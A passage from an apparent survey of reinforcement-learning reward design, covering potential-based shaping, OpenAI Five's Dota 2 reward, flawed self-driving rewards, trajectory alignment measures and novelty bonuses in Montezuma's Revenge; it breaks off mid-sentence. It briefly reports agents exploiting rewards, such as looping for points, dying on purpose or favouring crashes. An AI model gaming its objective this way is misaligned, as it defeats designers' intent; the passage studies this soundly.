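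Shaping can also penalize progress in a long corridor. If each square's potential is half its number, a step forward from square 10 earns $0.9 \times 5.5 - 5 = -0.05$. When potentials are positive, discounting reduces the next square's potential, and a small gain doesn't make up for the reduction. Müller and Kudenko recommend potentials that grow exponentially towards the goal, so that each increase is large relative to the previous potential.

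They also studied the effect of adding the same constant to every potential except at the end of a run. In theory this makes no difference, since it shifts every return by a constant. But it raises or lowers the reward for each ordinary step, which affects which moves look good at first. In one experiment, a Q-learning agent crossed a grid with a highly informative potential, based on the exact distance to the goal. The researchers tried starting value estimates of −1, 0 and 1 with several constants. When the task gave a reward only at the goal, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched the starting estimates.

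When the agent instead received a reward of −1 for each step, again only one constant helped, and its results still varied from run to run. Offsetting the penalty required large negative potentials. Since the potential has to be zero at the end of a run, ending a run in any way, even by running out of time, now brought a large reward. Some agents got stuck returning to the place where an earlier run had timed out.

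The constant also mattered for agents with neural networks. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Agents learned to solve the task reliably with only two of the constants, and did best with the one that cancelled the penalty of 1 per step. In Cart Pole the exact value hardly mattered, although constants that raised the step reward ruined performance. These tasks are small, but they show that a correct potential can fail for reasons the theorem does not cover.

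There is no general theory of when shaping speeds up learning, but Bahrpeyma lists a few partial results. One models a good hint as reducing the number of decisions between an action and the first informative reward, and shows that learning time can then depend on a small critical region of the environment rather than all of it. Another proves that certain hints reduce the amount of experience one particular exploration method needs.

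### Potentials that change during training

A designer may not have a good estimate of distance at the start, while the agent's own estimates improve as it learns. It would be convenient to update the potential along the way. Earlier proofs assumed a fixed potential, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, removed. If $\Phi_t$ is the potential at step $t$, the shaping term becomes

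$$F_t(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi_{t+1}(s') - \Phi_t(s).$$

The sum still telescopes because the agent loses the same value on leaving a state that it gained on arriving. If the designer raises the potential of square 3 from 1.5 to 2 while the robot is there, the robot must still lose 1.5 when it leaves. The conditions on bounded potentials and on the end of a run still apply. Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because no single set of starting values can reproduce a hint that keeps changing.

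Many modern algorithms make this pairing harder to maintain because they store past steps in a memory, called a replay buffer, and learn from each step repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns that if the program keeps the old potential for the state the agent left and recomputes only the potential for the state it reached, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. Recomputing both with the current potential is valid at any given moment, but the agent then faces a slightly different problem after every update, and the theorem does not cover how well a neural network learns under those changes. Researchers have also used changing potentials to put novelty bonuses into a form that leaves the best policy unchanged.

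### Advice that is not a potential

People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to put a number on every state. For example, on a grid with the goal in the bottom-right corner, they might advise "go right or down." A method called dynamic potential-based advice was meant to turn any such advice into a potential, but *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that it did not preserve the best policy.

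The method assigns a potential $\Phi(s,a)$ to each action in each state and learns these potentials during training, so that the shaping term comes to equal the advice. With an ordinary potential, the shaping term lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the agent can ignore it when choosing between them. If the potential also depends on the action, the shaping term lowers each value by a different amount, and the agent has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before it compares actions. According to the method's original proof, the agent needed to add back only the initial potential, which was zero. Behboudian and colleagues found that this is correct only for the first step, and that afterwards the agent has to add back the current potential, which is no longer zero. Without that correction, the advice influences the agent's choices just as a plain bonus would, and the agent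 can learn a policy that is not the best one for the original task, as happened with the bicycle.

They tested this on a two-by-two grid with an "expert" who gave the agent a reward of 1 for each move away from the goal. The agent never settled on the shortest path, even with more random exploration at the start. With the correction, it found the shortest path. But when they switched to good advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potentials of recommended actions become more and more negative as the advice accumulates. The agent therefore adds back a negative number larger in size than what the hint gave it, which discourages the actions the expert recommends.

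Their solution, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, leaves the task reward unchanged. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice. It chooses actions by a weighted combination of the two, and the weight on the advice falls from 1 to 0 during training. Once the weight reaches 0, bad advice can do no further harm. In their tests, this agent found the best path despite bad advice, and with good advice it learned faster than an agent without advice on a larger grid and in Cart Pole.

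The results make the method look a little better than it is, because the researchers chose how quickly the advice faded according to its quality. On the small grid, bad advice disappeared after 5 episodes and good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good has to guess how quickly it should fade.

### Knowing how far there is to go

To write the bicycle's reward, Randløv and Alstrøm needed to know the direction of the goal. Writing a potential requires more knowledge, because the designer must give every state a number that roughly measures its distance from success. On the 1999 grids, this meant knowing the distance to the goal and how often moves went in an unintended direction, or knowing the order of the flags and guessing the length of the whole task.

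The designer can get these numbers wrong without changing the task. If a wall stands between the robot and the charger, a potential based on straight-line distance will at first draw the robot into the dead end. But the robot loses the potential it gained there when it leaves, so staying or returning repeatedly brings no lasting advantage, and going around the wall remains the best policy. The mistake does slow training, perhaps considerably.

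This guarantee covers only the task reward as written. Adding a potential-based reward for progress around the course to the boat-racing game's score would not have changed how circling the lagoon compared with finishing the race. For many tasks, nobody can estimate the distance to success with much confidence, so designers often combine whatever hints seem useful and do without the guarantee.

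## Dota 2 and self-driving cars: hand-written rewards with many terms

Most rewards that combine several hints are weighted sums. The designer lists the events that seem to matter and gives each one a number, and the reward at each step is the sum of the numbers for the events that occurred. No theorem guarantees that the best policy under such a sum is the one the designer wants, so the result depends on which events and numbers the designer chooses. OpenAI used a reward of this kind to train a program that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2. Several published rewards of this kind for self-driving cars gave a higher return for crashing than for staying parked.

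### The reward for OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. Each player controls a character called a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience and has to get past the enemy's towers and barracks. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that controlled all five heroes on a team. It takes about 20,000 steps in a 45-minute game, whereas a chess game usually lasts 80 moves.

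A reward for winning alone is very sparse at that length, and discounting makes it weaker still. In the team's baseline experiments, the discount factor made future rewards fade over about three minutes, so a win 45 minutes away had a weight of $e^{-15}$, or about 0.0000003. The team therefore added rewards for things that human players generally agree are good. These are some of the main terms:

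| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero |
| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero |
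| Dying | −1 | The hero |

Killing an enemy has a negative weight because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the team wanted to reduce the total reward. The reward for health follows a curve, so a hero loses about 0.10 when its health drops from full to 90%, but 0.44 when it loses the last 10%. Team members who knew the game wrote the reward at the start of the project and made only minor changes afterwards.

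Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. One reason is that a hero earns reward for gaining gold but loses none when it spends or loses the gold. Under potential-based shaping, spending or losing gold would cancel the reward for gaining it.

OpenAI then adjusted these raw rewards in several ways. OpenAI Five learned by playing against itself, and if both teams could earn reward at once, they might learn to collect gold peacefully and never fight. To prevent this, OpenAI subtracted the opponents' average reward from each hero's own. *Dota Reward Function* (2018), a note posted under the user name dfarhi, points out that this also rewards defence, since a team that saves a tower avoids the deduction for losing it.

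Heroes become so much stronger during a game that most of the gold and kills come late. An agent trained on the unscaled rewards would neglect the opening. The team therefore multiplied every reward except the one for winning by $0.6^{T/10}$, where $T$ is the number of minutes played. A win is worth as much as 833 units of gold at the start of a game and about 8,300 after 45 minutes.

The last adjustment, which the team called team spirit, controls how far heroes share their rewards. If a hero's own reward is $\rho_i$ and the team average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

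$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho.$$

Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With $\tau = 0.3$, the first hero receives 0.76 and the others 0.06 each, while with $\tau = 1$ all five receive 0.2. Full sharing matches the aim of the game, because the team wins or loses together, but makes it hard to learn which of a hero's own actions helped. OpenAI raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training. In short tests, heroes trained only on their own rewards ($\tau = 0$) learned fastest at the very beginning, but those with $\tau = 0.5$ soon overtook them.

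### Training on wins alone

In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues also trained an agent only on wins and losses, with rewards that faded over an hour instead of three minutes. They measured skill with TrueSkill, a rating system based on match results. On their scale, random play has a rating of 0, and a player rated 8.3 points above its opponent wins about 80% of games.

To the researchers' surprise, the agent rewarded only for winning reached a rating of 155, well above the rating of about 100 for a program with hand-written rules. It needed much more experience than an agent with the full reward and played the opening less well, although it learned to coordinate fights towards the end. The version of OpenAI Five that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, and the experiment doesn't show whether a reward for winning alone would get that far. The extra terms certainly saved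 a great deal of computation in a project that trained for ten months.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

A driving reward has to cover more than a game reward, including progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel and passenger comfort. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers had combined these criteria. They collected every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that they could find at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue, and added some from respected driving venues, 19 in all. They chose 10 of these arbitrarily for closer study and asked their authors for missing details.

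They then applied eight sanity checks, most of which need only pencil and paper. Failing any of the first four reveals a flaw in the reward, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they are harmless | 13 of 19 papers used hints; of the 8 among them studied closely, none discussed a guarantee |
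| Preference order | A worse trip has a higher return than a better one | 7 of 9 failed |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 failed |
| Learnable loopholes | The reward encourages bad behaviour seen in trained agents | 1 mild case |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | No count given |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count given |
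| Trial-and-error design | The designer tuned the reward until the agent did well | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits parts of the learning problem | 9 of 10 |

The hints included penalties for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane and having the turn signal on. Avoiding these is usually good driving, but a car should change lanes when a pedestrian is behaving unpredictably at the roadside. Knox and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes instead of ways to achieve them, and keeping any hints in a separate function.

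To check the preference order, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. In the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, the car earned 1 for every metre of progress along its route and 0.05 for every km/h of speed it gained. It lost 2 if it moved completely onto the sidewalk or into the oncoming lane, and 0.00002 if a collision wrecked it, with proportionally smaller deductions for partial overlap or damage. On a 1 km route, a car that reaches 60 km/h and crashes halfway gets 500 for distance and 3 for speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for being wrecked, so its return is about 501, compared with 0 for the parked car.

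Six other rewards had the same fault, though one of them was for a racing video game, where a crash hurts nobody.

### How often a car may crash

A reward function that ranks staying parked above crashing can still give a higher expected return to a policy that crashes far too often than to staying parked. In his lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reward of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, which is higher than the return for staying parked.

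Knox and colleagues turned this into a measurement. They looked for the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. One of the two rewards that passed the parked-car test was for crossing an intersection. It gave 1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds. They assumed that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that a waiting car runs out of time after 20 seconds. The three returns are then

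- $1 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.8$ for a successful crossing,
- $-100 \times 0.01 = -1$ for staying put, and
- $-10 - 10 \times 0.01 = -10.1$ for a crash halfway across.

If $p$ is the probability of success, the car does equally well by driving or waiting when

$$0.8\,p - 10.1\,(1-p) = -1,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.835$. Under this reward, driving is better than waiting as long as the car crashes on fewer than about one crossing in six. At that rate there are about 5.06 successful crossings and half a failed one for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car travels roughly 0.11 km per collision.

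The strictest of the nine rewards allowed a crash every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times as far between crashes. Requiring even that standard at the intersection would mean raising the collision penalty from 10 to about 180,000.

These figures depend on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, but no reasonable change to them would close a gap of that size. A stronger objection is that a very large penalty can stop an agent from learning. A beginner crashes often, so it would get more reward by not driving, and if it learned not to drive, it would never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. The small penalty is then a temporary part of training and does not define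 good driving.

### Tuning until the car drives well

The penalties in these papers were probably low because low penalties worked during training. The eight teams that described how they designed their rewards all wrote a weighted sum and then changed its weights or terms until the agent learned a satisfactory policy, as the experts in the gridworld did.

Knox and colleagues suspect that this tuning is also why they found no obvious loopholes like the boat's. A designer who sees the car driving in circles will fix the reward. But the designer is much less likely to notice from watching the car that the penalty for a collision is too small, especially if the agent has learned to avoid most collisions. The tuned reward may then fail with another algorithm, a longer training run or a different road.

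Weighted sums remain common in driving research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that adding a reward for staying near the lane's centre to the usual safety terms can produce a car that follows others at low speed indefinitely. The driving benchmark *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) includes one agent trained with ten weighted terms and another with three. Both rewards use a coefficient of 2 for reaching the goal, but the coefficient for collisions is 3 in the ten-term reward and 0.5 in the three-term reward.

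Other researchers have gone back to simpler rewards. In *CaRL* (2025), the agent earns reward only for progress along its route. Serious infractions end the run, and lesser ones, such as speeding, reduce the reward at that moment. This reward overtook an established one with many terms when the researchers increased the number of samples in each training update from 256 to 1,024. As in Dota 2, a simple reward became practical with more computation. CaRL's reward would still fail the parked-car test, since a car that crashes halfway keeps the reward for the first half of the route and is penalized only by losing the chance to earn the rest.

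### Why Dota 2 went better

OpenAI Five's reward would also fail the check on shaping, because it mixes hints about good play with the reward for winning. But the developers could easily check whether the hints were working. During training, a separate group of computers kept playing the latest version against a pool of 83 earlier agents and updated its rating about every two hours. The rating depended only on who won, so it would have fallen if a version had increased its training reward by hoarding gold but lost games.

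The program lost to two professional teams in August 2018 and beat the world champions 2–0 the following April. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won.

Berner and colleagues think the reward probably influenced the program's style of play, which at first favoured large group fights over building up resources. OpenAI also reported a bug that gave the program a large negative reward for reaching level 25, but the program still beat good human players. jsevillamol, who discusses the bug in *jsevillamol's shortform*, a series of forum posts, suggests that small mistakes in a reward may do less damage than people often assume, but calls the evidence hardly conclusive. This seems right for a mistake that affects few games, but the parked-car test shows that a mistake in a central weight can do more damage.

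The closest equivalent in driving to Dota 2's win rate is distance per collision, but it ignores comfort, traffic law and how bad each collision was. It is also slow to measure. The estimates that Knox and colleagues used imply that a sober teenager drives roughly 75,000 km between crashes, so a test has to cover many times that distance to show that a car is safer than that driver. Researchers can cover it in simulation if the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic.

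### Comparing a reward's ranking with a person's

If there is no outside score, a designer can still ask someone which of two trips was better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is the full record of one run. The person chooses the better trajectory in each of several pairs, the designer computes which has the higher return, and the coefficient measures how often the two agree:

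$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}.$$

$P$ is the number of pairs on which the returns and the person's judgment agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ counts the pairs that tie only in their returns, and $Y_0$ those that tie only in the person's judgment. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It doesn't require a correct reward for comparison, and adding potential-based shaping doesn't change it.

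For example, a successful trip, a parked car and a crash make three pairs. The CARLA reward ranks two of them as a sensible person would but puts the crash above the parked car, so its coefficient is $(2-1)/3 \approx 0.33$. The intersection reward ranks all three correctly and scores 1, although it tolerates a crash every 110 metres.

The method can also compare mixtures of outcomes. Suppose the person prefers a parked car to a policy that crashes on one crossing in ten. The intersection reward ranks the two the other way, because it gives that policy an expected return of −0.29, higher than the −1 for waiting. The coefficient then drops to $(3-1)/4 = 0.5$. A high coefficient therefore shows agreement only on the comparisons that were included, and someone has to think to include comparisons that involve risk.

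In the 2025 paper, 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions. With access to the coefficient, they were 41% more successful at picking rewards that produced good policies. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reported a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight weights for Lunar Lander, a standard task where a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and chosen the better landing in each, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After every change to the weights, five participants received the returns of both landings in each pair, and the other six also received the coefficient.

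Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad in 63% of trials in the group with the coefficient and 20% in the group without it. The groups were very small, and the standard error of 0.20 in the second group implies that one participant's agent landed in every trial and the other four participants' agents never did. Participants with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload but still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 in the other group.

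Muslimani and colleagues therefore had a program choose the weights. The coefficient is hard to optimise because it jumps when pairs switch order, so they replaced the count with a smooth function of the difference in returns. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with the learned weights landed successfully 70% of the time, compared with 100% for the task's standard reward.

They had more success in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where they preferred shorter lap times. Their method raised the weight on progress from the default of 1 to 7 and cut the average lap from 276 to 271 seconds. A conventional method for learning from preferences lowered the weight to 0.5, because a few examples that the model could not fit cancelled out the rest. When the preferences favoured timid driving, their method set the weight on overtaking to zero and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The cars then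 had fewer collisions and finished further back.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Comparisons can only correct a reward for situations that someone has thought to include. To handle situations that nobody considered, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer wrote it for.

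In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target, preferably without crossing grass. The training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so the reward has no term for lava. A robot that optimizes this reward as written will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour in training. If $\tilde w$ are the written weights and $w^*$ the intended ones, then

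$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right),$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each terrain the robot crosses on average when it follows $\tilde w$ on the training maps, and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot works backwards from $\tilde w$ to the probable values of $w^*$. Since the training maps have no lava, the entry for lava in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and the intended weight for lava drops out of the calculation. The robot therefore learns nothing about that weight and remains as uncertain as it was before. It then draws a sample of plausible weights and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them, which usually goes round the lava.

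Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grids where 5% of the squares were lava. Robots using the method ran into lava less often than those that took the reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

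A robot that uses this method to avoid everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires solving a planning problem repeatedly, which is feasible on a small grid but hard on a real road. The researchers wrote the rewards themselves or drew them at random, so the experiments don't show whether real designers make the kind of mistakes that the model assumes.

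For the driving rewards, the method would help with only part of the problem. It could make a car cautious about a kind of road that the designer never considered. But it assumes that the written reward led to roughly the right behaviour in training, where collisions did occur. If the designer had accepted a policy that crashed too often, the car would treat those crashes as evidence of what the designer wanted.

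### What each event is worth

To write a reward as a weighted sum, a designer has to know which events matter and their relative worth. Dota 2 players have a good sense of both, and the developers could use imprecise weights because the win rate would reveal a serious mistake. Drivers also know which events matter, but few could say how many metres of progress are worth one collision. The published rewards for self-driving cars still implied such exchange rates, which nobody noticed until Knox and colleagues calculated them.

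They suggest putting every term in the same unit, money. Governments already put a monetary value on lives when they decide what to spend on safety. The US Department of Transportation, for example, used a value of $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. Passenger comfort and traffic offences are harder to price.

Sometimes no weight is right because the term itself measures the wrong thing. If the term is the fraction of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second for commuting.

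## Montezuma's Revenge: rewards for novelty

A designer who does not know which events matter can instead reward the agent for reaching anything new. Researchers have often tested this idea on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a 1984 video game that they run on a simulated Atari 2600. The player explores an underground pyramid, collects keys and treasure, and opens doors. The first level has 24 rooms full of traps.

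The first points come from a key in the first room. To get it, the player has to climb several ladders, cross a rope and jump over a moving skull, and loses a life for most mistakes. Burda, Edwards and colleagues estimate in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) that an agent moving at random finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the room once every few million. After that, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player.

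Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016) report in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* that most agents published by then scored close to zero on average in Montezuma's Revenge. Poor exploration was not the only cause, since Burda and colleagues point out that by 2018 several agents were reliably reaching about 2,500 points without any special exploration method.

### Curiosity as a reward

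Harlow's monkeys worked on puzzles that brought them no food, and computer scientists later looked for a reward that would make a program do something similar. In 1990 Richard Sutton proposed a bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently, like the one that helped the worm-eating agent. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber published two proposals in which the program has a model that predicts what it will observe next. One rewards the program when the model makes errors, and the other when the model improves. Most later novelty bonuses are based either on how often the agent has been somewhere or on one of Schmidhuber's two measures.

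### Counting visits

The usual way to use a novelty bonus, as *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) sets it out, is to train the agent on

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the task reward, $i_t$ is the intrinsic reward and $\beta$ is a weight. In a count-based method, $i_t = 1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, including the current visit.

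Suppose $\beta = 0.05$ and the robot in the corridor is on square 2. A step back would be its 100th visit to square 1 and earn $0.05/\sqrt{100} = 0.005$. A step forward would be its 4th visit to square 3 and earn $0.05/\sqrt{4} = 0.025$, so the bonus favours going forward. By the 10,000th visit to a square, the bonus is 0.0005, which hardly matters next to the reward of 1 at the charger.

The error in an average of $N$ measurements is proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so a bonus with the square root shrinks at the same rate as the agent's uncertainty about that state. Researchers have proved that in small environments, an agent with a bonus of this form will do nearly as well as possible after a limited amount of experience. Bellemare and colleagues cite a proof that no such guarantee is possible if the bonus shrinks as fast as $1/N$. With a $1/N$ bonus, the 100th visit would earn 0.0005, and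 the agent would stop exploring too soon.

### Counting screens that hardly ever repeat

Exact counts are no use in an Atari game, because the same screen rarely appears twice and almost every count would be 1. Bellemare and colleagues instead used a density model, a program that learns from past screens how probable each new one is. The model assigns a screen the probability $\rho$ before training on it and a higher probability $\rho'$ afterwards. They define the *pseudo-count* $\hat N$ and a total $\hat n$ so that one more sighting raises each by exactly 1:

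$$\rho = \frac{\hat N}{\hat n}, \qquad \rho' = \frac{\hat N + 1}{\hat n + 1}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

If seeing a screen once raises the model's probability for it from 2% to 3%, its pseudo-count is $0.02 \times 0.97 / 0.01 \approx 1.9$. If the probability rises only to 2.1%, the pseudo-count is about 19.6, because the model had already learned from many similar screens. The bonus was $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, so the agent would receive 0.036 for the first screen, 0.011 for the second and 0.5 for an entirely new one.

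The researchers tested the method on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. During the test, the chicken was at its starting point about 140,000 times and reached the far side 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were much lower than the true counts, but they started near zero, grew roughly in proportion to them and were higher for the more frequent event. The researchers also proved that a pseudo-count bonus encourages at least as much exploration as a bonus for *information gain*, which measures how much an observation changes a model's beliefs. They concluded that counting and curiosity are closely related.

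In Montezuma's Revenge, a deep Q-network with this bonus learned to travel consistently through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, or about ten days of play at normal speed. One run was consistently scoring 6,600 points by 100 million frames. The researchers also added the bonus to a different learning algorithm and tested it on 60 Atari games. The agent failed to beat random play by at least 50% in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) later replaced the simple density model with a neural network.

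### Rewarding prediction errors

A prediction error can also measure novelty, because a model usually does worse on things it has rarely seen. Predicting every pixel of the next screen would be wasteful, since much of the picture has nothing to do with the agent. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, therefore trained one network to work out which action the agent had taken from the observations before and after it. To do this, the network needs features $\phi$ that capture what the agent's actions affect, and it can ignore the rest. A second network predicts the features of the next observation, and the intrinsic reward is its squared error, scaled by a constant $\eta$:

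$$i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

They tested the method on navigation in VizDoom, a three-dimensional game, including a version with on-screen noise that the agent could not control. They also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros with no reward from the game.

### The noisy television

Rewarding prediction error has a serious weakness. If the robot passes a television showing static, it can never predict the next picture, so it earns a bonus for as long as it watches. It soon earns almost nothing for exploring the corridor, which becomes predictable.

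In 2018, Burda, Pathak and colleagues tested this by putting a television in a simulated maze. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) describe the agent as becoming "addicted" to the random images. Learning features that ignore whatever the agent cannot affect does not prevent this if the agent can change the channel, because its own actions then change the picture.

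Ordinary games can contain the same trap. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues mention a programmer who ran into it while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the images of bushes are naturally noisy. Burda and colleagues found it in Montezuma's Revenge. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. An agent with a bonus for prediction errors kept moving back and forth between two rooms. Near the boundary, it could not predict whether one more step would take it across, so the error never went away. The agent averaged 400 points, far fewer than an agent with no bonus.

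One remedy is to reward *learning progress*, as in Schmidhuber's second proposal. If a model's error on some event is $e_n$ before an observation and $e_{n+1}$ after it, the reward is

$$e_n - e_{n+1}.$$

In an unfamiliar room, the error might fall from 0.8 to 0.6, giving the agent a reward of 0.2. In front of the static, the error stays at 0.8, so the agent gets no reward. Burda and colleagues agree that rewarding the drop in error avoids the problem, but say that such measures tend to take too much computation for large-scale training.

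Another approach is to restart the visit counts in every episode. The agent then earns less and less for staying in one place, but can still earn a bonus for travelling through familiar places to reach new ones. This keeps the agent from getting stuck in front of a television only if the count ignores the picture. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, used such a bonus in a small maze and counted only the agent's position and whether it had the key. To choose what to count, the designer has to know which parts of the state matter.

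### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues kept the prediction error but changed what the agent has to predict. Their method, *random network distillation* (RND), uses two neural networks. The target network $f$ starts with random weights and never changes. It converts each screen $x$ into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning. The predictor network $\hat f$ trains on the screens the agent has seen and tries to produce the same numbers. The bonus is its squared error:

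$$i = \bigl\lVert \hat f(x) - f(x) \bigr\rVert^2.$$

The target always gives the same output for the same screen, so the predictor has a correct answer to learn and doesn't have to guess what comes next. When its error is high, the main reason should be that it has seen few similar screens. The researchers checked this by training a predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of another digit. The more examples of that digit it trained on, the lower its error was on new ones.

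"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" treats rewards from the game's points and rewards for novelty differently. The return from points stops when the game ends, but the return from novelty carries over into the next game. If the return from novelty also stopped there, the agent would have too much to lose by dying to risk a jump that might lead to a new room. If the return from points carried over, the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever. In the paper's experiments, a discount factor of 0.999 for points worked much better than 0.99. A reward 300 steps away has a weight of 0.74 with a factor of 0.999, but only 0.05 with 0.99.

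In the main comparison, each agent trained for 1.97 billion frames, more than a year of play at normal speed. All used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. The table also includes the earlier pseudo-count agent.

| Player | Mean score | Rooms and best results |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a bonus | 2,497 | |
| PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen | 400 | Went back and forth between two rooms |
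| Deep Q-network with pseudo-counts | 3,700 | 15 rooms; best run 6,600 points |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | Best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms |
| Average human | 4,753 | |

In a longer experiment, one run visited all 24 rooms, finished the first level once and reached 17,500 points. The mean score rose to 10,070 with eight times as many parallel copies of the game as in the main comparison.

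The bonus helped in only some games. In Venture, RND raised the mean score from 0 to 1,859, above the human average of 1,188. In Gravitar and Solaris, it made little difference. In Pitfall!, where rewards are even rarer, no agent scored any points, while the average human scores 6,464.

RND also had a side effect that could be seen only by watching the agent play. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach, so the agent rarely experienced them.

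### From novelty bonuses to Go-Explore

Other agents have since scored far higher. Go-Explore, which Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to a promising one by restoring a saved state of the game, and explores from there. It then trains a policy to repeat the best routes reliably. Go-Explore's mean score was over 43,000, or over 650,000 when the researchers specified which features of the game to track. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first agent to exceed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Its intrinsic reward combined novelty within an episode with RND's measure of novelty across all of training.

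The game is therefore no longer unsolved, but it is still useful for testing bonuses. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) used it to test a version of RND in which the target network also learns. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) used an RND agent to study how agents lose skills when they continue training.

### A bonus can make waiting worthwhile

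A novelty bonus can change the best policy, just as the bonus for riding towards the goal did for the bicycle. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues worked out when this happens in DoorKey, a small maze in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. Their bonus was $\alpha/n$ for the $n$th visit to a square in the current episode. An agent about to reach the goal can instead turn on the spot for $t$ steps, which count as further visits. Waiting is better if

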